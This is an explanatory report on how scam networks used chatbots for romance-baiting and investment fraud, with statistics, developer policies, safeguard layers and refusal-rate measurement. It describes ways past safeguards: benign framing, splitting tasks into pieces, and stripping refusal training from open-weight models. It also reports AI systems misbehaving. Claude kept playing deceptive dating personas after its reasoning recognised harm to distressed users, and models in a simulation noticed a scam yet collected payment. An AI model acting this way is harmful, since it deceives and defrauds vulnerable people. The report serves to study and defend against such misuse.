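# Chatbot misuse for investment fraud and cyberbullying: documented cases and how well safeguards refuse

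## Frauds, bullying and the safeguards chatbots have against both

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write fluent text on almost any subject, and some people have used them to cheat strangers out of money or to bully people they know. Their developers forbid both uses and have built safeguards against them. Evidence on how well the safeguards work comes from documented cases and from tests in which researchers send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. There is much more evidence of both kinds on fraud than on bullying.

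Benign framing means asking for harmful help while giving an innocent purpose, or none. Two invented requests show why it is difficult to guard against. In one, a user asks for a message that will persuade a retired widow to move her savings into a cryptocurrency exchange that does not exist. In the other, a user asks for a friendly note from a dating agency to a new member in her sixties. The first request is openly fraudulent, but an honest dating agency might make the second. The same swindler could make both, and the note may be more useful to him because it opens the conversation on which the rest of the fraud depends.

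In February 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had banned accounts whose owners committed cybercrimes while posing as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

### The offences

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines investment fraud as using false information to get people to invest, usually by promising large returns at little risk. The report is a yearly count of the online crimes that people report to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

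In romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering, the offender builds a false friendship or romance and uses it to lead the victim into a fake investment. The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) describes offenders who cultivate a victim for weeks or months before they mention money, and who present secrecy from the family as a sign of intimacy. The FBI describes a fairly standard sequence for cryptocurrency investment scams. The offender makes contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app and soon moves the conversation to a private messaging service. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, which displays invented profits, and the offender may offer loans so that the victim invests more. When the victim tries to withdraw, the offender demands "taxes" and "fees", collects those too, and disappears. Organised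 groups in Southeast Asia run much of this fraud using the forced labour of trafficked people.

Phishing is much quicker. The offender sends a message, often in the name of a bank or other familiar company, to trick the recipient into clicking a link, paying, or giving up private information. The FBI received 191,561 complaints of phishing and related impersonation in 2025, more than for any other crime, with losses of about $1,100 per complaint. It received 72,984 complaints of investment fraud, with losses of about $118,500 each. Phishing and romance-baiting call for different kinds of help from a chatbot, because phishing may need only one convincing email, while romance-baiting requires a long, consistent deception.

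Cyberbullying is repeated, deliberate harm to a person through digital messages or images, especially among young people. Harassment is broader, since it can happen at any age and offline. The FBI groups harassment and stalking in one category, which covers repeated words or conduct that serve no legitimate purpose and aim to annoy, alarm or distress a particular person. The category also covers a course of conduct that would make a reasonable person fear for their safety or suffer substantial emotional distress, which is closer to what most people mean by stalking. Fraudsters are usually polite because they need the victim's trust. Bullying may take only an insult, which is easier to recognise in text, but a cruel joke that only one classmate would understand can look harmless.

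### The scale of the harm

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.748 billion to online crime in 2025, up 59% from nearly $4.9 billion in 2024, according to the FBI. Complaints from this age group rose by only 37%, so the average loss also rose, to about $38,500. Investment fraud accounted for $3.5 billion of the group's losses. Across all ages, it cost $8.6 billion out of nearly $21 billion in reported losses.

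These sums include only what people reported. In a separate count by the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, reported scam losses rose from $12.8 billion in 2024 to about $16 billion in 2025, and the agency thinks even the higher figure is probably a fraction of actual losses. It estimated that older adults' true losses in 2024 might have been as high as $81.5 billion, compared with $2.4 billion reported. The Senate Aging Committee attributes this gap largely to embarrassment, confusion and the belief that nothing can be done.

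How much of this involved a chatbot is unknown. In 2025 the FBI labelled 22,364 complaints "AI related", with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment fraud. The label covers any complaint that refers to artificial intelligence, whether it involved cloned voices, faked videos of celebrities or written text. It leaves out victims who never suspected that a machine had drafted the messages, and the FBI thinks many victims do not realise the extent to which AI was involved. The $893 million could therefore be too high or far too low as an estimate of losses involving chatbots.

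The official count is much less useful for bullying than for fraud. The FBI has no category for cyberbullying. The closest is harassment and stalking, which had 21,557 complaints in 2025, of which 763 mentioned AI. These figures cover only people who complained to a federal crime centre, so they don't show what share of young people are bullied online. People who gave their age as under 20 filed only about 3% of all complaints, so the bureau probably never hears of most bullying between schoolchildren. Dollar losses, which make fraud easy to track, hardly apply to bullying.

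### What the developers forbid

All the major developers forbid fraud in so many words. On bullying their wording varies more.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and, under a separate heading, "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". They also forbid shaming minors for their bodies or appearance, but do not mention bullying by name.

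Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, is the most detailed. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page that tracks changes in such documents. The policy prohibits generating content for scams, phishing and extortion, and separately prohibits exploiting people because of their age, disability or economic situation. It also bars fake personas that falsely convince people they are dealing with a human, which would cover a chatbot left to conduct a romance by itself. On bullying, users may not "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" individuals, coordinate harassment, or compile personal information to harass someone. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* extends the rules to agents, which are models that operate websites and other software on a user's behalf, and prohibits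 using them to run harassment campaigns across several platforms or accounts.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans frauds and scams. It also bans misleading claims of expertise in areas such as finance when the aim is to deceive, which fits the fake investment adviser. Its clause on harassment and bullying includes "the insulting of others", which, read literally, covers much ordinary rudeness.

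SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which governs Grok, explicitly bans defrauding, scamming, phishing, stalking, defamation, doxing (publishing someone's private details) and digitally undressing real people. It does not name harassment or bullying, although its general ban on harmful or abusive activity would presumably cover the worst cases.

Read literally, some of these clauses would also forbid outside researchers from measuring refusals without permission. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids instructing its models, without prior authorisation, to produce harmful output.

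### Three layers of safeguard

A policy alone does not prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes work that includes writing the rules, influencing how the model is trained, enforcing the rules in real time and looking for new kinds of misuse. A user who makes a harmful request can face three obstacles.

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse. After the model has learned to produce fluent text, its developer trains it further on examples of requests it should decline, until it is likely to refuse similar ones. The model's answer depends on the whole conversation so far, so it may refuse to write a love letter for a user who asked five messages earlier for help naming a fake exchange, even if it would have written the letter had that been the only request. In a new conversation, the model normally no longer has access to the earlier request, unless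 the service carries notes over between chats.

The next obstacle is the content filter, a separate program that checks messages for prohibited material. A developer can run one on the user's message, the model's answer, or both. Some filters score an answer while the model is still producing it, so the service can cut it off partway. Because the filter is separate, it can catch an answer that the model should have refused to write. However, it often examines less of the conversation than the model does, sometimes only a single message. Filters also block acceptable material by mistake, and Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

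Account enforcement, the last layer, means detecting abusive users and suspending or banning their accounts. The company can review an account's history across many conversations and days. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes this process for the Gemini API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Google's models. Automated systems scan the traffic for harassment and other violations, and staff investigate projects whose activity is consistently suspicious. A help page on enforcing Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* adds that users who repeatedly violate the policy can lose access to the AI products or have their whole Google account restricted, though they can appeal. However, by the time a company bans an account, the user usually has the answers already.

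The dating-agency request shows why the account's history matters. A friendly note to a new member contains little for the model or the filter to flag, but an account that asks for four hundred such notes in a week, under a dozen different names, looks suspicious. Cyberbullying is also hard to identify from a single request, because by definition it consists of repeated acts, and one unkind message about a classmate does not show whether there were others before it.

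Developers combine the layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth. If a model wrongly answers one harmful request in five and a filter misses one harmful answer in five, only one request in twenty-five gets through, provided the two fail independently. But benign framing tends to defeat both for the same reason, so more requests can get through. Repeated attempts also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* found in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time.

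### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that the model runs on the developer's computers, but an open-weight model can run elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, others can reuse and modify the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on a private machine. Requests then don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer cannot filter them. The developer also has no account history to examine and no account to suspend.

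A downloaded open-weight model keeps its refusal training, because it is part of the weights, but the new owner can remove it with further training. The result is known as an uncensored model. A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can add its own filters and accounts, but a fraudster running a private copy has no reason to.

Developers of open-weight models still publish rules but have little means of enforcing them. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for its Llama models, for instance, gives an email address for reporting violations. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of Bengio's review, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. Criminals also give up little quality by switching to these models, which the *International AI Safety Report* put less than a year behind the leading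 closed ones at the end of 2025.

### What a refusal rate measures

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines or deflects. The compliance rate is the share that it fulfils, and some papers call this the attack success rate. For example, a researcher might send a model ten requests for help with a scam. If the model declines six, deflects one by giving advice on how to spot scams, and fulfils the other three, its refusal rate is 70% and its compliance rate is 30%.

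The same 70% refusal rate can hide large differences in how a model responds to different kinds of request. If five of the ten requests were openly fraudulent and five used benign framing, the model might have refused all five open requests but only two of the disguised ones. A researcher who wrote ten open requests would then have reported a refusal rate of 100%, and one who wrote ten disguised requests would have reported a rate near 40%. Results also depend on whether each request stands alone or is part of a multi-turn test, which makes several successive requests in one conversation.

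Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Large tests produce thousands of answers, so researchers often use an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. Suppose one of the six apparent refusals began with an apology and a warning about fraud but then supplied the scam email anyway. A grader that gave too much weight to the apology would record a refusal where a human reader would see compliance. Correcting that one answer lowers the refusal rate from 70% to 60%. Some researchers grade answers on a scale instead of classifying each as a refusal or compliance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, scores an answer's actionability, or how ready it is for use in a crime, from 1 to 6.

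Refusal rates measure how a model answers requests written by researchers, so even a perfect rate doesn't show how many people were harmed. Users who are refused can rephrase the request, try another chatbot, or write the message themselves. Those who get the text may never send it, and most recipients may ignore it if they do, but one good template can also go out to a hundred thousand people. A model that refuses 99 requests in 100 could contribute to more losses than one that refuses half, if organised criminals use the first and hardly anyone uses the second.

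## What scam networks asked chatbots to do

Most of what outsiders know about chatbots in organised fraud comes from the developers, who publish reports on some of the networks they ban. Developers can see what users typed and what the model answered, so these reports are detailed about the help scammers wanted but much vaguer about what happened to the victims.

### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) divides a scam into three steps. The ping is the first contact with a stranger. The zing stirs up a feeling, such as attraction, greed or panic, that makes the target easier to manipulate. The sting extracts the money.

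The investigators illustrated the steps with a network they named "Wrong Number", which probably operated from Cambodia. It ran a task scam, which promises people high pay for trivial online work and then charges them to collect their earnings. For the ping, the network used ChatGPT to write short job offers in languages including English, Swahili and Haitian Creole. The offers promised more than $5 for a single TikTok like, when some sellers of likes charged under $10 for a thousand. People who replied to the text message moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram.

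During the "zing", when scammers built recruits' trust, they used ChatGPT mostly for translation. They pasted in a recruit's message, had it translated into Chinese, wrote a reply in Chinese and had that translated back. They also showed recruits their "earnings" and sometimes paid them small amounts. At least once, a user asked the model to invent a conversation in which several people discussed their earnings. In the "sting", the scammers asked recruits to deposit up to several hundred dollars, buy cryptocurrency or pay a "handling fee". They don't appear to have used ChatGPT for the routine messages that greeted each new recruit, perhaps because they could send everyone the same text.

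Romance-baiting follows the same steps more slowly. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a network, also apparently in Cambodia, that often made first contact (the "ping") by commenting about golf on a social media post by a man over 40. Some of the posts were months or years old, and the scammers tended to pick men in the medical professions. The commenting accounts had profile pictures of young women, at least some of which were copied from real models or influencers.

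Within days the scammers proposed moving to a more private app, and ChatGPT translated increasingly affectionate messages. Some users asked for replies in the voice of a flirtatious young woman and gave the model a biography covering her education, job, home and hobbies. It typically mentioned that she dabbled in online investment. This set up the later pitch, in which she boasted of a large profit, often made on the advice of a relative in finance, and offered to guide the man through the same trades. When he tried to withdraw his money, ChatGPT also helped the scammers make excuses.

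### One network, four scams

A Cambodian network that OpenAI exposed in July 2026 ran several of these frauds at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) places the network in or around Poipet, a city that journalists and others have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. These are guarded sites, often in Southeast Asia, where workers, many of them trafficked, run scams. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp.

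Some users in the network sold fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold, while others conducted long romances under false names. A third group posed as staff of gambling sites and offered fake bonuses and winnings, and a fourth posed as police and told people to pay fines for serious crimes. The schemes overlapped. For example, a dating persona could build trust and then introduce the gold trading. OpenAI regularly sees networks move between types of scam like this. Changing the story probably takes little effort, because the same staff, translation and payment instructions work for all four.

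For the "ping", or first contact, the scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate WhatsApp and Telegram conversations and to create social media posts. The "zing", which was meant to excite or frighten the target, varied with the scheme. Investment scams promised guaranteed, "risk-free" returns, romance scams used romantic messages, and gambling scams pressed targets to act before a bonus expired. Some messages told the target to keep the conversation secret. For the "sting", the scammers demanded activation fees, payment of made-up fines or deposits to unlock rewards, and then asked for a screenshot of the transfer as proof.

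The network also used ChatGPT to generate images of passports, legal notices, stock-purchase confirmations, gambling screens and a cryptocurrency trading interface. A scammer can send a picture of a trading screen in a chat as evidence of a profit. Similarly, a scammer posing as a policeman can send a forged legal notice to a target who may never have seen a real one.

Much of the remaining activity was office work. Users made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits. They kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and they translated discussions of visa overstays. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention, escape attempts and the criminal liability of people whom traffickers had forced to scam. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, but some of these users may have been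 victims themselves.

### Investment advisers who did not exist

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) describes groups, probably based in Cambodia and Nigeria, that invented investment firms and satisfied clients. They built websites, bought advertisements and ran social media accounts in the names of supposed trading experts. These personas invited people into private messaging groups, then steered them to fake trading platforms. The groups used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, produce website content and do basic research.

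One of the Cambodian operations asked ChatGPT for detailed biographies of its experts and the firm's imaginary employees, then had it write social media messages in each character's voice. The scammers often pasted in what appeared to be a message from a target and asked the model to continue the conversation as the adviser, although a person still chose what to send.

Another Cambodian operation sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, inviting people to WhatsApp groups whose names resembled that of a legitimate investment firm. One message reached an OpenAI investigator, who followed what came next. Anyone who joined a group soon saw about half a dozen accounts discussing investment, all invented by the scammers. One played an expert and the others played investors with varying confidence and experience. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single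 block, so they had scripted the investors' doubts as well as the answers, and a newcomer with the same doubts could watch someone else overcome them. Eventually the expert would suggest that the newcomer try investing too.

When WhatsApp banned the groups, the operators used ChatGPT to write an excuse, which was that a competitor had falsely reported them.

The Nigerian operation asked for step-by-step advice on how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with social media advertisements, hide its location and avoid the platforms' restrictions. It also directed the model to a platform's published terms of service and asked whether its proposed advertisements complied, which an honest advertiser might well ask too.

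OpenAI concluded that the scam operations it banned in 2025 mostly added AI to scams that already worked, to run them faster and on a larger scale. The fake adviser and the planted clients are old tactics, but translating their messages used to require someone who knew the language.

### Lawyers for people who had already lost money

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "False Witness", a network that ran recovery scams, which offer to get back money that someone lost to an earlier fraud. The network used at least six fake law firms and impersonated real attorneys and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. One website copied the centre's appearance, and its "file a complaint" button sent victims to the scammers on Telegram.

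For the zing, ChatGPT drafted reassuring messages in which the supposed lawyers claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court and promised to charge nothing until the client had recovered everything. In the sting, they broke that promise by asking for a 15% "service fee" before releasing the money, a deposit to activate an account, or a consultation fee, and they gave instructions for paying in cryptocurrency.

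The most common request was again for translation, sometimes with an instruction to reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. Some users also had the models produce fake attorney registration records and bar association membership cards, including one for the New York State Bar Association. Others obtained fake confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere, since a fake lawyer can present secrecy as a legal duty.

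The FBI had already warned the public about fraudsters who pose as lawyers and target vulnerable people, particularly the elderly. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Shares Tips to Spot Fake Lawyer Schemes Targeting Crypto Scam Victims* describes an update to that alert, dated 13 August 2025. OpenAI linked the alert to the network it banned. The FBI advises people to demand notarised proof of identity from a supposed lawyer before going any further, and a generated membership card would not meet that requirement.

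According to the FBI, cryptocurrency scam victims reported losing another $9.9 million or more to fictitious law firms between February 2023 and February 2024. This type of fraud was therefore already costing people money before OpenAI published its case on the "False Witness" network. The total covers every such scheme in the complaints and ends two years before that publication, so it does not measure how much "False Witness" took.

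### From typed replies to automated lovers

In most of these cases, a person copied the victim's messages into the chatbot and its answers back to the victim. "Date Bait", another Cambodian network in the February 2026 report, automated part of this process. It consisted of a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one customer whose own software used OpenAI's API.

Scammers targeting young men in Indonesia used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a high-end dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis". They paid to show the advertisements to men with interests such as golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements linked to a chatbot that the scammers had instructed to act as a flirtatious receptionist. It offered each man a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a promotional code.

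On Telegram, the man received both automated replies and messages from staff using ChatGPT. The receptionist's language became more romantic and sexually explicit, and she invited him to join a dating platform. There he saw profiles of "available girls" and a stream of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on their prizes. A "mentor" then took over and pressed him to complete a series of increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a "VIP card" or paying a hotel deposit.

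The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill". In one letter, they told a victim he would receive a bonus after paying 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI's caption converts the sum to $12,000, but it was worth about $1,200 at the time. ChatGPT also produced daily status reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his estimated "kill" value. Once a man had paid as much as he could, the scammers apparently blocked him and closed the case.

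Scammers have also used other developers' models. Anthropic (2025) described a Telegram bot marketed to romance scammers, which gave its more than 10,000 monthly users access to several AI models. Its operators advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies and offered other models for improving profile pictures. Users could get messages suited to different stages of a romance, for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea, but had to send the messages themselves.

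By April 2026, one company had automated most of the conversation on its dating apps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps with Claude's help, then used Claude to play many of their users while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 90 for each person reached.

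About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make the rest credible. They took video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude could not do. When they sent messages, they tapped one of three replies suggested by another company's model. Users paid for messages and matches with coins they bought in the app, but Anthropic does not say how much they spent. This differs from romance-baiting because the studio charged people to keep talking rather than leading them to a fake investment. The case shows that an operator can keep thousands of fake romances going without a person writing each reply.

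### Why single requests look innocent

In these cases, scam networks mostly asked chatbots for translations, biographies and replies, which people also want for ordinary reasons. Couples who do not share a language translate their messages, novelists and game designers invent characters with jobs and hobbies, and shy people ask for help answering someone they like. A request to translate a Chinese sentence about missing someone and hoping to hear about her day contains no sign of fraud.

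The request itself does not reveal the deception. In the golf case, the woman did not exist, the man did not know this, and the scammer planned to introduce a story about investment in a few weeks. A scammer asking for a translation has no reason to mention any of this, and often does not need to hide his purpose because the request works without a stated one. This is the simplest form of benign framing, and it results as much from how scammers divide up their work as from any attempt to fool the model.

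Several networks also needed translation because their operators spoke Chinese and their targets read English, Japanese or Indonesian. In "Date Bait", even the supervisors and workers needed a translator to understand each other. A developer could refuse to translate affectionate messages, but that would turn away many honest users. The scammers could also switch to an ordinary translation service, though they would lose some fluency and the ability to ask for a particular tone.

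An account's history can expose such requests, as with the invented dating agency's four hundred notes. But a network can spread the work over many accounts and sessions without trying to hide it, because different employees do different jobs.

The model also answered some requests that were suspicious on their face. A membership card for a real bar association in the name of a nonexistent lawyer has few honest uses, and the same is true of a daily list of the amounts to extract from named people in a final "kill". One user in the "Date Bait" network gave his occupation as "scammer" when he asked ChatGPT for tax advice. OpenAI does not give the wording of the requests for forged documents, so it is impossible to tell whether the users disguised them well, perhaps as film props or samples, or the model answered obviously suspicious ones.

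The studio behind the dating apps controlled Claude through a system prompt, the standing instructions that an app's operator gives a model before any user writes. Anthropic found that these instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion or role-playing app, and that no single exchange revealed the deception or the charging. Yet the instructions also told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. An honest companion app might also tell a model to stay in character. Its users know they are talking to software, but Claude could not see that the dating apps' users had been misled.

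In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character. Its failure to stop in those exchanges was therefore not due to a lack of information.

### How far to trust the published cases

Companies choose which cases to publish and tend to pick interesting ones. Anthropic states that its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. That total also includes hackers and political influence campaigns, and it cannot show how common scams are among all the accounts the company bans.

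Chance and outside help also affect what investigators find. The Poipet inquiry started with WhatsApp, an independent researcher pointed Anthropic to the Telegram bot, and two of the Cambodian operations happened to text an OpenAI investigator. Cambodia appears in nearly all of OpenAI's scam cases. Organised fraud may be concentrated there, but investigators who have studied several Cambodian networks are also better at recognising the next one. A lone swindler who uses a chatbot briefly to write a few love letters is unlikely to appear in the published cases.

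Coverage is also uneven between companies. Google (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to create very realistic phishing messages and that it had disabled the accounts involved, but phishing is a different kind of fraud from investment fraud. No developer can observe a network that runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

Figures for victims are even weaker, because most come from what the scammers typed. OpenAI inferred from such messages that the Poipet network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it could not verify mentions of individual losses in the thousands of dollars. In the "Date Bait" case, OpenAI describes a network "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but later explains that the scammers' own inputs suggest they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. People who are targeted do not necessarily lose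 money. Workers may also inflate their results to please a supervisor, and they have little reason to record the people who never replied.

The "Wrong Number" case offers firmer evidence, because recruits demanded refunds and so had probably paid. In the romance-baiting conversations, some men called out the scam or told the sender to leave them alone, and some of the network's public comments got no response. The scammers had equally fluent translations in their failed and successful attempts, so fluency alone was not enough to make a scam work.

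It is therefore hard to say how much a chatbot added to the harm. OpenAI thinks the way a network reaches people, whether by mass texting or targeted advertising, plays a significant role in its success, however much AI it uses. It considers targeted advertisements a key driver of the success of "Date Bait". That seems plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because the scammers used its product.

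OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers were using it to commit them. The real ratio could be considerably lower, because scammers who ask for a translation are harder to count than people who paste in a suspicious text and ask whether it is genuine.

The largest gap in OpenAI's accounts of these scam networks is that they do not mention any refusals. This could mean that ChatGPT refused nothing or that the investigators left the refusals out. OpenAI does report refusals in some other cases. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, it notes that its models would not write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. The February 2026 report mentions a refusal in a case of state-linked harassment.

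Anthropic gives slightly more detail. In a case involving malicious software and a phishing page, Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks. On the dating apps, it stayed in character in effectively all the sampled exchanges. This difference is consistent with benign framing making refusals less likely, but the two cases involve different offences and Anthropic does not give the size of the dating sample. Published cases could not yield a fair refusal rate even if the companies reported every refusal, because investigators write about networks that got enough help to keep coming back. A scammer who was refused on the first day and went elsewhere would have left them very little to describe.

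## How scam compounds use chatbots, and how well one earned trust in a trial

People who have worked in scam compounds can describe who uses chatbots there and under what conditions, which developers cannot see from what scammers type. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting. They then ran a trial in which a language model tried to win the trust of people who thought it was human, and they tested two kinds of safeguard.

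### Who does the talking

The interviews took place between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and for safety they took notes instead of recording. The sample is large for such a hard-to-reach group, but it isn't random and leans towards people who got out.

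Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into first contact (the "hook"), weeks or months of building trust (the "line"), and taking the money (the "sinker"). These stages roughly match OpenAI's "ping", "zing" and "sting".

The researchers worked out who did what in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that the division's own HR personnel confirmed. About 87% of the staff, or some 260 people, worked on the hook and the line. The other 13% handled extraction, strategy, money laundering and the technical systems. The researchers' abstract presents the 87% as a share of scam labour in general, but it comes from this one division. Insiders from other compounds described a similar split of work, so the share elsewhere may well be close.

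Most of this conversation follows a script. Workers learned from playbooks and pasted in prepared dialogue. Early on, they had to find out a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience so the team could decide whether to continue. One survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry because the job suggested financial independence and most men would not ask about the details. Language models can produce this kind of repetitive, scripted text, which is why the researchers consider the 87% ready for automation.

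### Daily use of ChatGPT

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day. Thirty described connecting through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

Workers mainly used ChatGPT to rewrite rough drafts in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional; to translate messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Italian; and to write replies after pasting in a victim's latest messages or the whole chat. One worker who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could vary the emotional tone. OpenAI found very similar uses in the accounts of the networks it banned. Fewer than 35% of the 34 workers described anything more automated, such as generating many versions of a "wrong number"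 greeting or letting one worker answer several victims at once.

Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, gave a similar account of four months in KK Park, a compound on the Myanmar-Thai border, in Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025). He said a recruiter had promised him a customer service job in Bangkok, and that he was abducted at the airport. He described working in a room with hundreds of other forced labourers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT.

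Okindo targeted American estate agents, whom he found through their advertisements on property websites. He posed as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency. The bosses supplied a script for each day of the week, including when to bring up cryptocurrency, and he used ChatGPT for whatever the script did not cover. When an agent asked about the housing market in an American town, Okindo copied the question into the chatbot and sent back its answer. He was supposed to persuade at least two agents a day to deposit money. He said workers who missed their quotas were beaten and shocked with electric batons.

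Reuters could not verify every detail of Okindo's account, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds, and his story resembled those of about a dozen other forced labourers. OpenAI said that its model refuses requests that break its anti-fraud rules and that its investigators cut off violators. But a question about house prices in Alabama breaks no rule, so the model had no grounds to refuse it.

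A Burmese man whom Reuters did not name said that ChatGPT's release in 2022 had transformed his forced work in romance scams. He could court dozens of people at once with generated poems and flirtatious messages, and he thought the better writing made victims trust him more.

By 2026 there was evidence that some compounds had moved beyond copying and pasting. In the Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to Myanmar, described posing as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella, with four days to make each target fall in love. His software was built on American AI models, and he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out suggest that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, so most of them must have received very little of his attention.

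Michael Di Girolamo, an analyst at the non-profit C4ADS, examined software of this kind with the news agency's help. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) describes two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. One combined translation into more than 100 languages with a role-playing chatbot, powered by GPT-4, that users could give knowledge of a particular industry. The other sent automated replies across 15 messaging platforms. A companion program took random screenshots of workers' desktops and used AI models to report on their behaviour. Di Girolamo learned much of this from websites and source code, which show the features on offer but not how often scammers used each one.

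Built-in tools may also make abuse harder for a developer to trace, because the requests come from a software company's account rather than the scammer's. After the Associated Press shared its findings, OpenAI banned three accounts that had supported scams.

### Why people still close the deal

Insiders consistently said that low-level workers hand the victim over to senior staff for the sinker once trust is secure. This stage is short, and one clumsy message can waste weeks of preparation. Senior staff have to improvise when the victim hesitates while coordinating the fake platform, the invented transactions and the laundering. Gressel and colleagues therefore expect people to keep control of this stage even if models take over the earlier ones. In OpenAI's "Date Bait" case, however, scammers used ChatGPT to draft demands for the final payment.

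Cost had so far kept compounds from fully automating their scams. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying to use a model through an API. The researchers heard of bots that sent greetings before a person took over, but not of any compound where a model handled the whole courtship, let alone the whole scam.

The price of using models has since become a much weaker obstacle. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) instructed ten current models to play a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same model also played the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, and model use cost about 2.5 cents per payment. These simulated buyers usually paid by the third turn, so a courtship lasting weeks would cost far more. But even a thousand times 2.5 cents is only $25, while people reported losing an average of about $118,500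 to investment fraud in 2025.

The experiment also gives some evidence about whether models would carry out the extraction. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, while Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations. In 133 conversations, the model playing the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages but took the money anyway. Asking a simulated buyer for $70 is much easier than talking a frightened person out of withdrawing their savings, so the insiders' argument for keeping experienced staff still has some force.

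Compounds may have other reasons to keep their workers. The business is already very profitable, and captives can bring in money in other ways. One insider's family paid $40,000 to get that person out of Myanmar. Gressel and colleagues nevertheless consider full automation inevitable, partly because a scam run by software has no building for the police to raid. That seems plausible for some operators, and the Chinese dating-app studio that Anthropic exposed had already automated most of its conversations by April 2026. It is less clear that automation would end forced labour. Stephanie Baroud, an Interpol analyst, told Fortune (2025) that she was not sure AI would reduce trafficking, because criminal networks could use their established routes for other purposes.

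### Seven days on WhatsApp

To test whether a model could do the line workers' job, the researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university community and connected networks. Four took part in a pilot and 32 entered the main study. Ten of the 32 withdrew, leaving 14 women and eight men from 12 countries, most with degrees. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, without knowing that one was a language model.

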